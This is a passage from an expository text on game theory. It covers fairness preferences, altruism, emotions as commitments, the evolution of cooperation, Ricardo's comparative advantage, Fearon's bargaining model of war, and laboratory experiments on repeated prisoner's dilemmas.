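Ann's w doesn't depend on Bob's wealth or behavior. Fehr and Schmidt (1999), in *A Theory of Fairness, Competition, and Cooperation*, proposed a different motive, inequity aversion. A player's utility is her own goods minus α times the other player's lead if he is ahead, or minus β times her own lead if she is ahead. We can think of α as envy and β as guilt. Fehr and Schmidt assume that α is at least as large as β, and that β is below 1 because a player with a β of 1 would be willing to throw away a dollar to reduce her lead by a dollar.

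If Ann robs a cooperating Bob, she finishes 5 ahead and her utility is 5 − 5β. Cooperating would give her 3, which is at least as good when β ≥ 0.4. If Bob defects, she gets −5α from cooperating and 1 from defecting, so she defects. So when both farmers have a β above 0.4, they are in an assurance game.

Each player's choice then depends on what they expect the other to do, and defection is the safer choice. With α = 1 and β = 0.6, Ann will cooperate only if she is at least about 86 per cent sure that Bob will. Mutual defection is risk dominant for any α and β that Fehr and Schmidt allow, because envy makes being robbed even worse. In their later survey, *The Economics of Fairness, Reciprocity and Altruism*, Fehr and Schmidt (2006) use expectations to explain why people cooperate more when an experimenter calls the dilemma a "community game" than when he calls it a "Wall Street game".

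An inequity-averse Ann will not knowingly let an egoist exploit her, so if she knows that Bob is an egoist, both defect. But if Bob moves first and Ann can see his move, she will match it. He then cooperates, because mutual cooperation gives him 3 and mutual defection gives him 1. If Ann instead had an empathy weight of 1/2, Bob would defect, because she would defect if he had cooperated and cooperate if he had defected.

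Cooperation is more fragile in larger groups. Suppose four farmers can pay into a fund that returns half of each contribution to every one of them. Fehr and Schmidt prove that if one of the four is a known egoist, the only equilibrium is that nobody pays, however guilty the others would feel about free riding. The result changes if the farmers can punish each other cheaply. A player with an envy parameter α of 1 will give up a dollar to take two from someone who is ahead of her, and a player with an α of 4 will give up a dollar to take only $1.25. A single player with enough envy and guilt can then make it worthwhile for everyone to contribute. Her envy makes the threat of punishment credible, although envy made cooperation riskier in the two-player game.

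Researchers dispute how well the model describes people. Fehr and Schmidt chose a spread of α and β to fit bargaining experiments and report that it roughly fits several other games. Binmore cites Avner Shaked's objection that the bargaining data only narrow the range of possible values, and that Fehr and Schmidt picked particular values within that range using information they should not have used. Fehr and Schmidt concede that the model fails when one player simply divides a sum of money. It predicts that she will give half or nothing, but many people give something in between.

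The model also leaves out why Bob acted as he did. In *Incorporating Fairness into Game Theory and Economics*, Rabin (1993) assumes that people will make sacrifices to help those who are kind to them and hurt those who are unkind, but are less willing to do so the more they have to give up. Kindness depends on intentions, so a player's utility depends partly on her beliefs about what the other player believes. In a fairness equilibrium, each player maximizes this utility and everyone's beliefs are correct. Mutual defection in the prisoner's dilemma is always a fairness equilibrium. When the stakes are small, mutual cooperation is one too, because each player is being as kind as he can to the other. When the stakes are large enough, mutual defection is the only one. Rabin also proves that no game guarantees that the players will part on good terms.

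### Why kindness can weaken deterrence

Grim trigger's threat is credible among egoists because mutual defection is an equilibrium of the single round. Above w = 1/4, mutual defection is no longer an equilibrium, so the threat is no longer credible. At w = 1/2, a farmer who carries out the threat gets 1.5 a season, but he would get 2.5 by cooperating while the other defects.

Two farmers who both have a w of 1/2 can use another threat. After a raid, they can switch to an equilibrium in which the offender cooperates while the victim robs him every season, and neither gains by departing from it. The offender gains 0.5 from the raid but loses 2 in every later season, so the threat deters raids if δ is at least 0.2, compared with 0.5 for egoists under grim trigger. Mutual empathy makes peace easier to keep in this case, provided that both farmers accept who is to submit.

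The difficulty is worse if only Ann cares. The single round then has just one equilibrium, in which Bob gets 5 and Ann gets nothing, so reverting to it after a raid would reward Bob. One way to give Ann a reason to punish him is for both to defect for two seasons after any raid and then return to cooperation, restarting the two seasons if either fails to defect. This deters Bob if δ + δ² ≥ 1, or δ is at least about 0.62. In the first season of punishment, defecting lowers Ann's utility by 1 but avoids a loss of 3 two seasons later, so she is willing to do it if 3δ² ≥ 1, or δ ≥ 0.58. The kinder she is, the more patient she must be to punish him, and if her w were 1, she would need a δ of at least 0.87.

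*The Socially Optimal Level of Altruism* (Povey, 2012) separates three effects of altruism. Altruists are less tempted to harm others, less willing to punish, and less hurt by some punishments, such as a fine that goes to people they care about. The first effect helps cooperation and the other two weaken deterrence. In Povey's model of repeated punishment, the efficient equilibrium cannot be sustained when altruism is high but just short of complete. A near-perfect altruist is still tempted to do something that hurts others only slightly more than it benefits him, and someone equally altruistic hardly wants to punish him.

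*Altruism within the Family Reconsidered* (Bernheim and Stark, 1988) argues that altruists struggle to enforce agreements because they may be very reluctant to punish betrayal. It also argues that altruists invite exploitation and may do something undesirable to prevent it, which can leave everyone worse off.

A game with invented numbers shows how. In spring, Ann can plant with Bob or alone. Planting together brings Bob 1 and leaves Ann with a spare sack of grain, worth 3 to her. Planting alone brings her 2 but leaves her nothing to give away. In summer, Bob can either work his own field to grow food for the winter, which lowers his payoff by 2, or idle and have none. Winter food is worth 8 to him, and Ann's sack would be enough. Ann's w is 1/2.

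If they plant together and Bob idles, Ann will hand him the sack, because he gains 8, which she values at half, and she gives up only 3. Bob foresees this and idles, so he ends up with 9 and Ann with nothing, and her utility is 4.5. If she plants alone, she cannot rescue him, so he works. He ends up with 6 and she with 2, and her utility is 5. Ann therefore plants alone. If she had cared nothing for Bob, they would have planted together and he would have worked, leaving her with 3 and him with 7. Her altruism therefore leaves each of them worse off by 1.

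Ann's problem is that she decides about the sack last. Dijkstra (2002), in *Samaritan vs Rotten Kid*, works out when the order of moves lets an altruist get what she most wants from selfish agents. She can get it by moving first if a selfish agent's action, at the margin, affects only his own payoff, or by moving last if he cannot change how much she must give up to benefit him by a given amount. Bob can change that amount, because by going hungry he makes one sack of grain worth 8 to him. But his summer's work affects only himself, so Ann would get what she most wants if she could commit in spring to keeping the sack.

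### Emotions as commitments

Emotions may provide such commitments. Jack Hirshleifer developed this theory in *On the Emotions as Guarantors of Threats and Promises* (1987), as did Robert Frank in *Passions within Reason* (1988). *The Emotional Moves of a Rational Actor* (Reed and DeScioli, 2017) traces the theory's origin to the game theory of credible threats and promises. It uses game theory to explain why people have emotions, whereas others use emotion to explain why people act irrationally.

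Anger can make a threat of retaliation credible. Suppose Bob has one chance to raid Ann's barn and take 2 from her. She can then burn his hay, in which case she loses another 1 and he loses 4. If Ann is calm, she gains nothing by burning the hay, so her threat isn't credible and Bob raids. But if anger makes revenge worth more than 1 to her, she will burn it, leaving Bob with a net loss of 2. Bob foresees this and leaves the barn alone, so Ann loses nothing.

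Ann's temper protects her only if Bob knows about it. He will raid unless he thinks there is at least an even chance that she would retaliate. If he misjudges her and raids, she loses 3, whereas a calm Ann would lose 2.

Guilt makes promises credible, as anger makes threats credible. With the usual payoffs, the first farmer in Hume's harvest example would get 3 by returning his neighbour's help and 5 by keeping his labour for himself. If breaking his word would make him feel guilty enough to outweigh the extra 2, he will return the help. A neighbour who knows this will help him, and both get 3 instead of 1. Even a neighbour who is unsure should find helping worth the risk if he sees at least a one-in-three chance that the first farmer is prone to guilt.

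Pinker (1997), in *How the Mind Works*, asks why people have emotions that they cannot control. On the commitment theory, Ann's anger would not deter Bob if she could control it, because he would expect her to calm down as soon as revenge would hurt her. *Credible Threats* (2025) sets out a theory in which spoken threats act on beliefs and emotions, and can have dramatic effects where standard analysis predicts none.

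The main objection is mimicry. Someone who looks honest but feels no guilt gets 5 where an honest person gets 3, so selection should favour people who fake honesty well, until nobody trusts an honest appearance. People can fake anger too. In *Emotions*, Collins quotes Richard Nixon describing his "Madman Theory", a plan to make the North Vietnamese believe he was capable of anything. Binmore calls the belief that others can read our dispositions the Transparent Disposition Fallacy. He notes that Charles Darwin considered the idea at length and rejected it, and that newspapers are full of successful deceit.

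Frank replies that the signs of emotion are hard to fake, because people have little control over blushing and some facial muscles. He accepts that some cheats will succeed. Checking takes effort, so people check only when there are enough cheats.

Suppose a farmer can find out for certain whether a neighbour is honest, but checking lowers his payoff by 0.5. If a share h of neighbours are honest, helping without checking brings him 3h on average. Checking, and then helping only the honest, brings him 3h + (1 − h) − 0.5, which is more when h is below 1/2. If more than half are honest, nobody checks, cheats get 5, and their numbers grow. If slightly fewer than half are honest, everyone checks, cheats get 1, and their numbers fall. The honest share therefore settles at one half. But if fewer than a quarter are honest to begin with, a farmer does better by helping nobody than by checking, so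 nobody helps anyone and honesty brings no advantage.

Binmore's newspaper example is a good argument against perfect transparency, but Frank's theory relies on a weaker assumption, that cheats find the signs of honesty harder to produce than honest people do. Analysing a game cannot establish that this assumption is true.

### How such preferences could evolve

Natural selection acts on the goods people end up with, not on the satisfaction they get from helping others. It therefore favours concern for others only if that concern leads to more offspring, or to more copies of the genes behind it. According to Hamilton's rule, selection favours helping a relative when rb > c, where c is the number of offspring the helper forgoes, b is the number of extra offspring the relative has, and r is their relatedness, which is 1/2 for full siblings and 1/8 for first cousins.

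The rule has the same form as the condition on w. If evolution gave people an empathy weight equal to their relatedness, siblings would swap caps, since their relatedness of 1/2 is above the threshold of 1/3, but cousins would not. The farmers' dilemma would become a game of chicken between siblings.

Binmore traces kindness towards strangers to the same source. Everyone in an ancestral hunter-gatherer band was related in some way, so a general readiness to make small sacrifices served people well. He thinks this explains why most people will give up a little for a stranger, but only a tiny number regularly give up a lot.

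Robert Trivers (1971) explained how help between unrelated animals could evolve, developing a suggestion that Pinker credits to George Williams. An animal that gives up a little to help another gains if the other later returns the favour, provided it can recognise those that don't and refuse to help them again. Trivers argued that emotions regulate this exchange in people. Gratitude prompts us to return favours, anger to punish cheats, and guilt to make amends after cheating. These emotions make people act much as tit for tat would, without working out the value of future rounds, and people may feel them even in encounters that will never be repeated.

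Whether concern survives among strangers who meet only once depends on what they can see and whom they meet. Suppose that some farmers have a w above 2/3, the rest are egoists, and they meet at random. A caring farmer gets 3 from meeting another caring farmer and 0 from meeting an egoist. An egoist gets 5 from meeting a caring farmer and 1 from meeting another egoist. Egoists therefore do better whatever the share of each type, and concern dies out.

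Making preferences visible would not save these caring farmers, because egoists would rob them anyway. It would help inequity-averse farmers, who could get 3 by cooperating with each other and 1 by defecting against egoists, while egoists would get 1 from everyone. Visibility therefore benefits kind farmers only if they refuse to cooperate with egoists.

Unconditional concern can still spread if caring farmers mostly deal with each other, as they might in families or small villages. Suppose a share k of everyone's meetings is with their own type and the rest are random. A few caring farmers among egoists average 3k and the egoists average about 1, so concern spreads if k is above 1/3. Once nearly everyone is caring, a rare egoist averages 5 − 4k and the caring farmers average about 3, so k must be above 1/2 to keep egoists from spreading.

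Groups of altruists may also outdo other groups. In Povey's simulations, punishment can weaken this advantage, so less altruism evolves. He finds that society may be better or worse off as a result.

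## Theory: when trading beats seizing

A farmer who neither fears nor cares about his neighbour may still leave him alone if the neighbour is worth more as a trading partner than as a victim. The economist David Ricardo gave the best-known argument for the value of such partners in 1817, when he showed that two countries can both gain from trade even if one is better at making everything.

### Comparative advantage

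Ricardo's example has England and Portugal each making cloth and wine. The table gives the hours of work that one unit takes.

| | Cloth | Wine | One of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| **England** | 100 | 120 | 220 |
| **Portugal** | 90 | 80 | 170 |

Portugal needs fewer hours to make either good. But England needs 120 hours to make an extra unit of wine, enough time to make 1.2 units of cloth, while Portugal gives up only 80/90, or about 0.89, units of cloth. Portugal therefore has a comparative advantage in wine, meaning that it gives up less cloth than England to make a unit of wine. England has a comparative advantage in cloth.

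Suppose England has 220 hours to spend and Portugal 170, just enough for each to make one unit of cloth and one of wine. If each makes only the good in which it has the advantage, England produces 2.2 units of cloth and Portugal 2.125 units of wine. After they swap one unit of cloth for one of wine, England has 1.2 of cloth and 1 of wine, and Portugal has 1 of cloth and 1.125 of wine. Each has more of one good and no less of the other than it would have had without trade, and the same holds at any price between 0.89 and 1.2 units of cloth for a unit of wine.

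In his theory of comparative advantage, Ricardo compares trade with self-sufficiency. *Why comparative advantage does not help horses* points out that this assumes each partner can refuse to trade and be left alone. Horses never had that choice, so the theory doesn't apply to their dealings with their owners. It also doesn't apply to a country whose neighbour can conquer it.

If England's ruler conquers Portugal, having the English make cloth and the Portuguese make wine still produces the most, but he now decides who gets it. If he leaves the Portuguese half a unit of each good to live on, England has 1.7 units of cloth and 1.625 of wine, compared with 1.2 and 1 from trade. Trade is better for him only if he would lose more than that difference through conquering and guarding Portugal and through unwilling workers producing less. Ricardo's figures for hours of labour don't include these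 losses.

A conqueror may also want the land and have no use for the people. The same essay accepts that Europeans could have become richer by trading with Native Americans and leaving them their land, but that they may have become richer still by taking it. Comparative advantage shows that trade beats isolation, but whether trade also beats seizure depends on how likely the conquerors are to win and how much they would lose by fighting.

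### The bargaining model of war

Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, begins with the fact that fighting is wasteful. Suppose two sides dispute a prize worth 1. If they fight, side 1 wins all of it with probability p and side 2 wins it otherwise, and fighting costs them c₁ and c₂. War is worth p − c₁ to side 1 and 1 − p − c₂ to side 2. Side 1 prefers a peaceful share x to war if x is above p − c₁. Side 2 gets 1 − x and prefers that to war if x is below p + c₂. Both sides therefore prefer any x between p − c₁ and p + c₂ to fighting, and such an x exists whenever fighting costs either side anything.

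In Fearon's example, the prize is $100, each side has an even chance of winning a war, and fighting costs each side $20. War is therefore worth $30 to each on average, so both prefer any split that gives each side more than $30.

The division need not be fair. If side 1 would win nine times in ten, war is worth $70 to it and minus $10 to side 2, so side 2 would rather hand over the whole $100 than fight. Where the division falls within the range also depends on who can make demands. If side 1 can take part of the prize and leave side 2 to accept or fight, it takes everything up to p + c₂.

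In the model, war interrupts trade. If the two sides in the even contest also trade, and each would lose another $15 when trade stopped, the range of settlements that both prefer to war widens from $30–$70 to $15–$85. A peaceful settlement is easier to find, but a side that can dictate terms can now take $85 instead of $70. Gains from trade make war less attractive to both sides but do not determine which side collects those gains.

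Fearon's result assumes that the sides can divide the prize finely. He notes that rivals can usually compensate each other with money or concessions elsewhere, even when the prize looks indivisible, as the Spanish throne did in 1870. They can also draw lots, as Mafia bosses have done to allocate building contracts. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, argues that war over an indivisible prize is itself a destructive lottery, so both sides would prefer a peaceful one with the same odds. However, the loser of the draw could still fight.

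### Why they fight anyway

If a better deal always exists, then when two sides go to war, something must have kept them from making it. Fearon finds two main possible reasons: each side may know things that the other doesn't and have reason to lie about them, or neither may be able to trust the other to keep the deal.

In the $100 example, each side has an even chance of winning a war, and fighting would cost side 1 $20. Suppose fighting would cost side 2 either $5 or $40, and side 1 considers these equally likely. Side 2 would accept a demand for $55 in either case. It would accept a demand for $90 only if its cost is $40, and otherwise there would be a war worth $30 to side 1. Demanding $90 therefore yields $60 on average, so side 1 makes the larger demand and accepts an even chance of war.

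Side 1 learns nothing if side 2 announces that war would cost it only $5, because side 2 would say the same if its cost were $40. Mobilising troops is more convincing because it raises the chance of a war that neither side wants, and a side with a higher cost of war is less willing to take that risk.

Fearon illustrates this with the crisis of July 1914. Russia warned the German ambassador that it would not tolerate military measures against Serbia, but it had reason to say so whether or not it meant to fight. Germany's foreign secretary had already told his ambassador in London to expect "some blustering in St. Petersburg". Before the war of 1904, Russia's leaders thought they could almost certainly beat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff thought Japan had a 50 percent chance of winning if it attacked at once. The Russians would have had no reason to believe Japan's claims about the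 quality of its troops. Japan could have corrected them only by explaining how it planned to win, which would have made the plan less likely to work.

Hidden military strength may not account for many wars. If it did, leaders should become less confident of winning when an opponent refuses to back down, but Fearon knew of no clear case of this in any crisis. He suggests that plain misjudgement may matter more. Powell adds that uncertainty explains long wars poorly, because each side knows the other well after a few years of fighting. He also points to Britain, which went to war in 1939 as better information about Hitler's aims convinced it that no acceptable concession would satisfy him.

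### Deals that nobody can guarantee

A commitment problem can cause war even if both sides are fully informed. One source is the advantage of surprise. Suppose a side wins 65 per cent of the time if it attacks first and 35 per cent if the other does, and war costs each side 0.1 of the prize. Attacking first is then worth 0.55 of the prize, so each side needs at least that much to hold back, and they can't both have it. In general, no peaceful division can hold when striking first rather than second raises a side's chance of winning by more than c₁ + c₂, the two sides' combined costs of war.

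Repetition doesn't solve this problem as it solved the farmers' dilemma, because grim trigger and tit for tat work only if the victim survives to retaliate, and a successful surprise attack may leave no survivors. But Fearon doubts that first-strike advantages have often been large enough to rule out every deal. The European powers of 1914 had lived in peace with the same weapons until that July. He thinks such advantages more often raise the risk of war by narrowing the range of possible deals, which leaves less room for error when the sides are also bluffing.

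Shifts in power cause trouble more often. Suppose two states share a pie worth 1 every year and the discount factor δ is 0.9, so the whole stream is worth 10. War reduces each state's payoff by 1, a tenth of that total, and the winner keeps the stream for good. One state would win a war today with probability 0.7, but from next year that probability will be 0.2.

War now is worth 0.7 × 10 − 1 = 6 to the declining state. If it waits, the rising state can give it at most this year's whole pie, worth 1. From next year, the rising state could get 0.8 × 10 − 1 = 7 by fighting, so it won't settle for less than 7, which leaves at most 3 for the declining state. Waiting is therefore worth at most 1 + 0.9 × 3 = 3.7, which is less than 6, so the declining state attacks.

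Powell's method gives 3.7 as the value of waiting, which is a high estimate. In Fearon's version, the rising state dictates terms once it is strong and leaves the other state only what it could then get by fighting, which is 0.2 × 10 − 1 = 1. On that assumption, waiting is worth 1.9.

Both states would be better off with an enforceable deal than with war. War is worth 6 to the declining state and 2 to its rival, and it destroys the remaining 2. If the declining state received 0.7 of the pie every year, it would have 7 and its rival 3. But next year the rival could get 7 by fighting, so it would not keep to its 3, even if it had promised sincerely. Fearon stresses that the declining state may fight now even if it does not fear a later attack, because of the peace it would have to accept once its rival is stronger.

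The speed of the shift can decide whether the states fight. Suppose the same fall from 0.7 to 0.2 takes six years, in equal steps. The rising state can then hand over the whole pie for six years and 0.3 of it each year afterwards. That is worth about 6.3 to the declining state, which is more than war, and the rising state would never gain by fighting instead. If the fall takes five years, even the most generous credible offer is worth only about 5.9, and war follows. Powell shows that large, rapid shifts in power underlie preventive war, and that surprise attacks fit the same pattern, because a state that holds back gives its rival the chance to strike.

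A rising state may be able to keep the peace by giving away some of its new strength. Fearon interprets the old European practice of "compensation" this way. States that gained territory were expected to let other states gain too, which gave them less reason to attack before the balance of power shifted further.

Concessions can themselves shift power. In 1939 Stalin wanted some small islands in the Gulf of Finland, apparently to protect Leningrad. The Finns refused, partly because they expected him to use the islands to press for more, and the two countries fought a war that Fearon thinks both wanted to avoid. In later work that Powell describes, Fearon showed that this problem leads to war only if some concession would abruptly change the odds of winning a war. If each small piece of land changes the odds only slightly, the weaker state does better to concede piece by piece than to fight.

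### Producing and stealing

So far we have assumed that weapons take no effort to make. But a farmer who makes spears has less time to grow grain. Garfinkel and Skaperdas (2006), in *Economics of Conflict*, survey models in which people divide their effort between making things and taking them.

Suppose Ann and Bob each have 100 hours to split between farming and arming. An hour of farming yields one sack of grain, an hour of arming yields one weapon, and nobody's grain is secure. If Ann has G₁ weapons and Bob has G₂, the fraction G₁ᵐ/(G₁ᵐ + G₂ᵐ) is either Ann's negotiated share of all the grain or her chance of winning all of it. The exponent m measures how decisive fighting is. With 60 weapons against Bob's 50, Ann's fraction is 52 per cent at m = 0.5, 55 per cent at m = 1 and 86 per cent at m = 10.

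When both spend G hours on arms, one more hour of arming by Ann raises her fraction by m/(4G). The total harvest is 2(100 − G), so she gains m(100 − G)/(2G) sacks. If she had spent that hour farming, it would have produced one sack, and she would have kept half of it. She stops arming when the gain falls to half a sack, at G = 100m/(m + 1).

| Decisiveness (m) | Hours each spends on arms | Sacks each ends up with |
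|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 20 | 80 |
| 0.5 | 33 | 67 |
| 1 | 50 | 50 |

At m = 1, the two sides lose half the grain they could have grown, though neither gains any at the other's expense and they may never fight. Both would be better off unarmed, but that is not an equilibrium, because either could then take the whole harvest with a single spear.

Security reduces arming as much as indecisive fighting does. If walls protect half of each farmer's grain, arming at m = 1 falls from 50 hours to 25.

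When farmers are unequally productive, the less productive one can end up with more grain. Suppose Ann grows four sacks an hour and Bob one, with m = 1 and all grain at risk again. Ann gives up four times as much grain as Bob for each hour of arming, so she spends about 42 hours on it and Bob about 83. Bob ends up with two thirds of the harvest, or 167 sacks, and Ann with 83. If each could keep what they grew, Ann would have 400 sacks and Bob 100. Skaperdas (1992), in *Cooperation, Conflict, and Power in the Absence of Property Rights*, likewise finds that an agent's power falls as the productive value of its resources rises, other things being equal. He also finds that even agents who meet only once need not fight, and that one can dominate the other while they cooperate.

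Differences in wealth also shrink. If Ann and Bob are equally productive but have 120 and 80 hours, both spend 50 on arms at m = 1 and they divide the harvest equally. Jack Hirshleifer called this the paradox of power. It arises because the poorer side has more to gain from taking and less to lose by not producing. The result holds only while the gap is moderate. At m = 1, a side with less than a third of the other's hours would put all of them into weapons and still have fewer. In these models, then, a weak agent may hold its own against a somewhat stronger one, but it has no assurance of doing so against one that is vastly stronger.

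In Hirshleifer's *Anarchy and Its Breakdown* (1995), people can keep defending their own property without a ruler if extra fighting effort brings strongly diminishing returns (a low m) and everyone's income stays above the minimum needed to survive. Otherwise the arrangement collapses into disorder or gives way to something more organised, such as a hierarchy. Hausken, in *The Stability of Anarchy and Breakdown of Production* (2006), objects that Hirshleifer treats each side as a single actor, although each member of a real group would rather leave the fighting to others. Hausken's model includes this incentive, and in it production and fighting can continue side by side even when m is above 1.

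### When patience leads to war

A higher δ makes cooperation easier in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, but Garfinkel and Skaperdas describe how it can make cooperation harder when one war can settle matters permanently. Suppose two equal states each get half of a yearly pie of 1, and each spends 0.2 a year on arms to deter the other. Each would lose 1 by fighting a war, whoever won, but would have an even chance of taking everything, and the winner would no longer need arms. War would leave each state's average share of the pie unchanged and save it an average of 0.2 a year on arms from next year on. At δ = 0.5 that saving is worth 0.2 today, so they keep the peace. At δ = 0.9 it is worth 1.8, so they fight. War becomes the better choice once δ is above about 0.83.

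Powell describes the same mechanism, in which a state fights to remove a threat because deterring it forever would cost more. An agreement to disarm would save more than a war would, but either side could secretly rearm. In *Cooperation, Conflict, and the Costs of Anarchy*, Fearon (2018) finds that states can limit their arms only so far before war becomes tempting, and that arming for deterrence makes peace less valuable.

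The folk theorem's conclusion that sufficiently patient players can sustain cooperation depends on both sides surviving a defection. An eliminated player cannot punish the defector in later rounds, and a patient rival will value being safe from retaliation.

Trade can have a similar drawback. If two sides dispute a resource they could sell, access to a market may raise its value and lead both to arm more heavily. Garfinkel and Skaperdas show that the cost of the extra arms can exceed the gains from trade, leaving both sides worse off than they would be without the market. We therefore need historical evidence to judge whether trade has reduced violence.

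### Agents that want only so much

So far, we have assumed that twice as much of the prize is worth twice as much to each side. People seldom feel that way about large gains. Suppose that an agent with x units has utility u(x) = x/(x + 10). This utility is bounded, because it never reaches 1 however large x becomes. The first 10 units bring it to 0.5, and the next 90 add only 0.41. Suppose the agent can have 40 of the 100 units in peace, or fight for all 100 and get nothing if it loses. We ignore the cost of fighting.

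| | Linear utility | Bounded utility |
|---|---|---|
| **A sure 40 units** | 40 | 0.80 |
| **85% chance of 100** | 85 | 0.77 |
| **95% chance of 100** | 95 | 0.86 |

The bounded agent fights only when its chance of winning is above 88 per cent, so it keeps the peace at 85 per cent and fights at 95. An agent with linear utility fights in both cases, because its threshold is 40 per cent.

The bounded agent is risk-averse, so it prefers a sure amount to a gamble with the same average. Fearon shows that if both sides are risk-averse, they both prefer some peaceful divisions to war, even when war costs nothing. Two equally matched agents with this utility would each accept as little as 8.3 units of the 100 to avoid a fight. That makes agreement easy, but an opponent who knows how cautious an agent is can exploit it.

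Such agents also dislike wars with extreme results. If a war would end in either a 75–25 or a 25–75 split, with equal probability, each would need about 40 units to stay at peace, because even the loser would get 25. They fear a winner-take-all war far more, so they would accept less to avoid one. Decisive weapons can therefore lead risk-averse rivals to arm more but fight less.

The curvature of the agent's utility over the amounts at stake restrains it, and a ceiling does not guarantee much curvature there. The function x/(x + 10,000) has the same ceiling of 1 but is almost straight up to 100. An agent with that utility would give up its sure 40 for any chance above 40.2 per cent of getting 100. The square root of x has no ceiling, yet an agent with that utility would need a chance of 63 per cent. We therefore cannot predict whether an agent will be content with 40 units or with 40 million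 if we know only that its utility is bounded.

An agent that is satisfied with what it has may also start a war. Suppose the first agent, whose utility is x/(x + 10), has 40 units but sees some risk that its neighbour will later take them all. It could fight now with an 85 per cent chance of victory, and would be safe if it won. The expected utility of peace is 0.8 times the chance of keeping the 40 units, and that of war is 0.77, so the agent attacks if the risk of losing them is more than about 3.4 per cent. Without that risk it would keep the peace, because the chance of gaining its neighbour's land isn't enough to justify risking its own.

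A floor on utility causes a different problem, because penalties cannot deter an agent that is already at the floor. Suppose that nothing can be worse for an agent than having no units, which has a utility of 0. A destitute agent considers a raid with a 10 per cent chance of winning 10 units. If the raid fails, the victim will impose a penalty equivalent to losing 50 units. An agent with linear utility and no floor would expect to lose 44 and would not raid. The agent with the floor, for which 10 units have a utility of 0.5, expects to gain 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05 and raids. Raising the penalty to 500 would not change its decision.

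The victim can restore deterrence by giving the agent something to lose. A little over half a unit is enough, if the agent keeps it by staying at home and forfeits it when a raid fails. This is less than the one unit that the raid would take from the victim on average.

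## Laboratory experiments on repeated play and punishment

In a laboratory, experimenters choose the payoffs and the chance of another round, so they know in advance when retaliation should sustain cooperation. To approximate an endless game, they tell subjects that each round will lead to another with a fixed probability, which serves as δ. Alvin Roth and Keith Murnighan introduced this method in 1978. When they raised δ from about 0.1 to 0.9, cooperation in the first round rose only from 19 to 36 per cent, and in a second experiment it was lower at 0.9 than at 0.5. But their subjects played against an experimenter who followed a fixed strategy, and were not paid in proportion to their points.

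### Random and fixed endings

Dal Bó (2005), in *Cooperation under the Shadow of the Future*, avoided both problems with 390 students in Los Angeles, who played each other and earned a dollar for every 200 points. After each round, someone publicly rolled a four-sided die to decide whether the game went on. Other groups played games of a fixed, known length equal to the average length of the random ones. If people cooperate only because they will meet several times, cooperation should be about equally common in both kinds of game. If they cooperate because cheats can expect punishment, it should be more common in the games with random endings.

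The table gives the percentage of subjects who cooperated in each round, leaving out the first three games, in which they were still learning.

| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **¾ chance of another round** | 46 | 41 | 39 | 35 |
| **Exactly four rounds** | 35 | 22 | 19 | 11 |

About 9 per cent of subjects cooperated in single-round games, so by the known last round subjects were behaving much as if they had never met before. They did not follow the unravelling argument all the way back to round 1, where a third still cooperated. But over ten games of four rounds, overall cooperation fell from 32 to 21 per cent. Dal Bó suggests that people rarely face a known last meeting in everyday life, so some bring habits that do not suit the laboratory.

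He also tested whether the exact threshold matters. In both of his games T was 100 and S was 10. R and P were 65 and 35 in the first game, and 75 and 45 in the second. Grim trigger needs a δ of at least 35/65, or 0.54, in the first game and 25/55, or 0.45, in the second. At δ = 0.5, mutual cooperation is therefore an equilibrium only in the second game. Both players cooperated in 3 per cent of rounds in the first game and 19 per cent in the second. In theory, one-sided cooperation is also possible in the first game but not in the second, but the difference in how often it occurred was small and could easily have been chance.

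### Equilibrium or risk dominance

Nineteen per cent is still far below the full cooperation that the second game allows, possibly because the players were inexperienced. In *The Evolution of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, Dal Bó and Fréchette (2011) gave 266 New York students far more practice. Each student played between 23 and 77 repeated games, with a new random partner for each. They fixed T at 50, P at 25 and S at 12, and varied R and δ to produce six treatments. Cooperation was an equilibrium but not risk dominant in some treatments, and was both in others.

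The fourth column below shows how confident a player must be that the other will play grim trigger, rather than always defect, for cooperating to be worthwhile. Cooperation is risk dominant when that figure is under 50 per cent. The last column shows the observed rate of cooperation in first rounds.

| R | δ | Equilibrium? | Confidence needed | Cooperated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | ½ | no | – | 10% |
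| 32 | ¾ | yes | 81% | 26% |
| 40 | ½ | yes | 72% | 19% |
| 48 | ½ | yes | 38% | 39% |
| 40 | ¾ | yes | 27% | 61% |
| 48 | ¾ | yes | 16% | 85% |

Cooperation rates in the treatments diverged as subjects gained experience. Where cooperation was not an equilibrium, it fell from 29 per cent in the earliest games to about 6 per cent after more than a hundred rounds. Where it was an equilibrium but not risk dominant, it fell from 31 to 22 per cent. It rose on average only where it was risk dominant, from 47 to 71 per cent, and even there it ended lower than it began in three of the nine sessions. Dal Bó and Fréchette fitted a learning model to their subjects' behaviour and simulated a thousand games. In the simulation with R at 48 and δ at ½, cooperation stayed at around 40 per cent, although it was risk dominant and better for everyone.

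Dal Bó and Fréchette (2016), in *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, pooled data from 15 papers because results from a single laboratory with one set of payoffs might be a special case. The data cover 32 treatments, 2,415 subjects and some 157,000 choices. By the seventh game, 14 per cent of subjects cooperated in the first round where cooperation was not an equilibrium, and 49 per cent where it was. The figures were 16 per cent where cooperation was not risk dominant and 56 per cent where it was. When cooperation was an equilibrium but not risk dominant, people cooperated about as little as they do in games with a single round.

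The pooled data also confirm that S, the payoff from cooperating alone, affects cooperation, although it does not appear in the condition for equilibrium. In two treatments with δ at ⅞, cooperation was risk dominant and the temptation to cheat was fairly similar. The loss from cooperating alone, relative to the gain from mutual cooperation, was about ten times as large in one treatment as in the other. About a third of subjects cooperated where the loss was larger, compared with 86 per cent in the other treatment.

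Cooperation becomes possible at the equilibrium threshold, but people come close to full cooperation only when δ is well above the threshold for risk dominance. For the two farmers, the equilibrium threshold was 0.5 and the risk-dominance threshold was 0.6. On this evidence, a prediction of peace between them would be poorly supported at a δ of 0.65 and fairly well supported at 0.9.

Luck also affects whether subjects cooperate. In the pooled data, they were 12 percentage points more likely to open with cooperation if their previous partner had done so, and 6 points more likely if their previous game had lasted 15 rounds instead of five. Yet the new partner was usually someone else, and the length of one game doesn't predict the length of the next. Two groups with the same payoffs can therefore drift towards different habits, as Skyrms's stag hunters did. Experience may also explain Roth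 and Murnighan's weak result. The survey estimates that, with their payoffs, raising δ from 0.1 to 0.9 increases cooperation by only 13 points in a subject's first game but by 61 points by the fifteenth.

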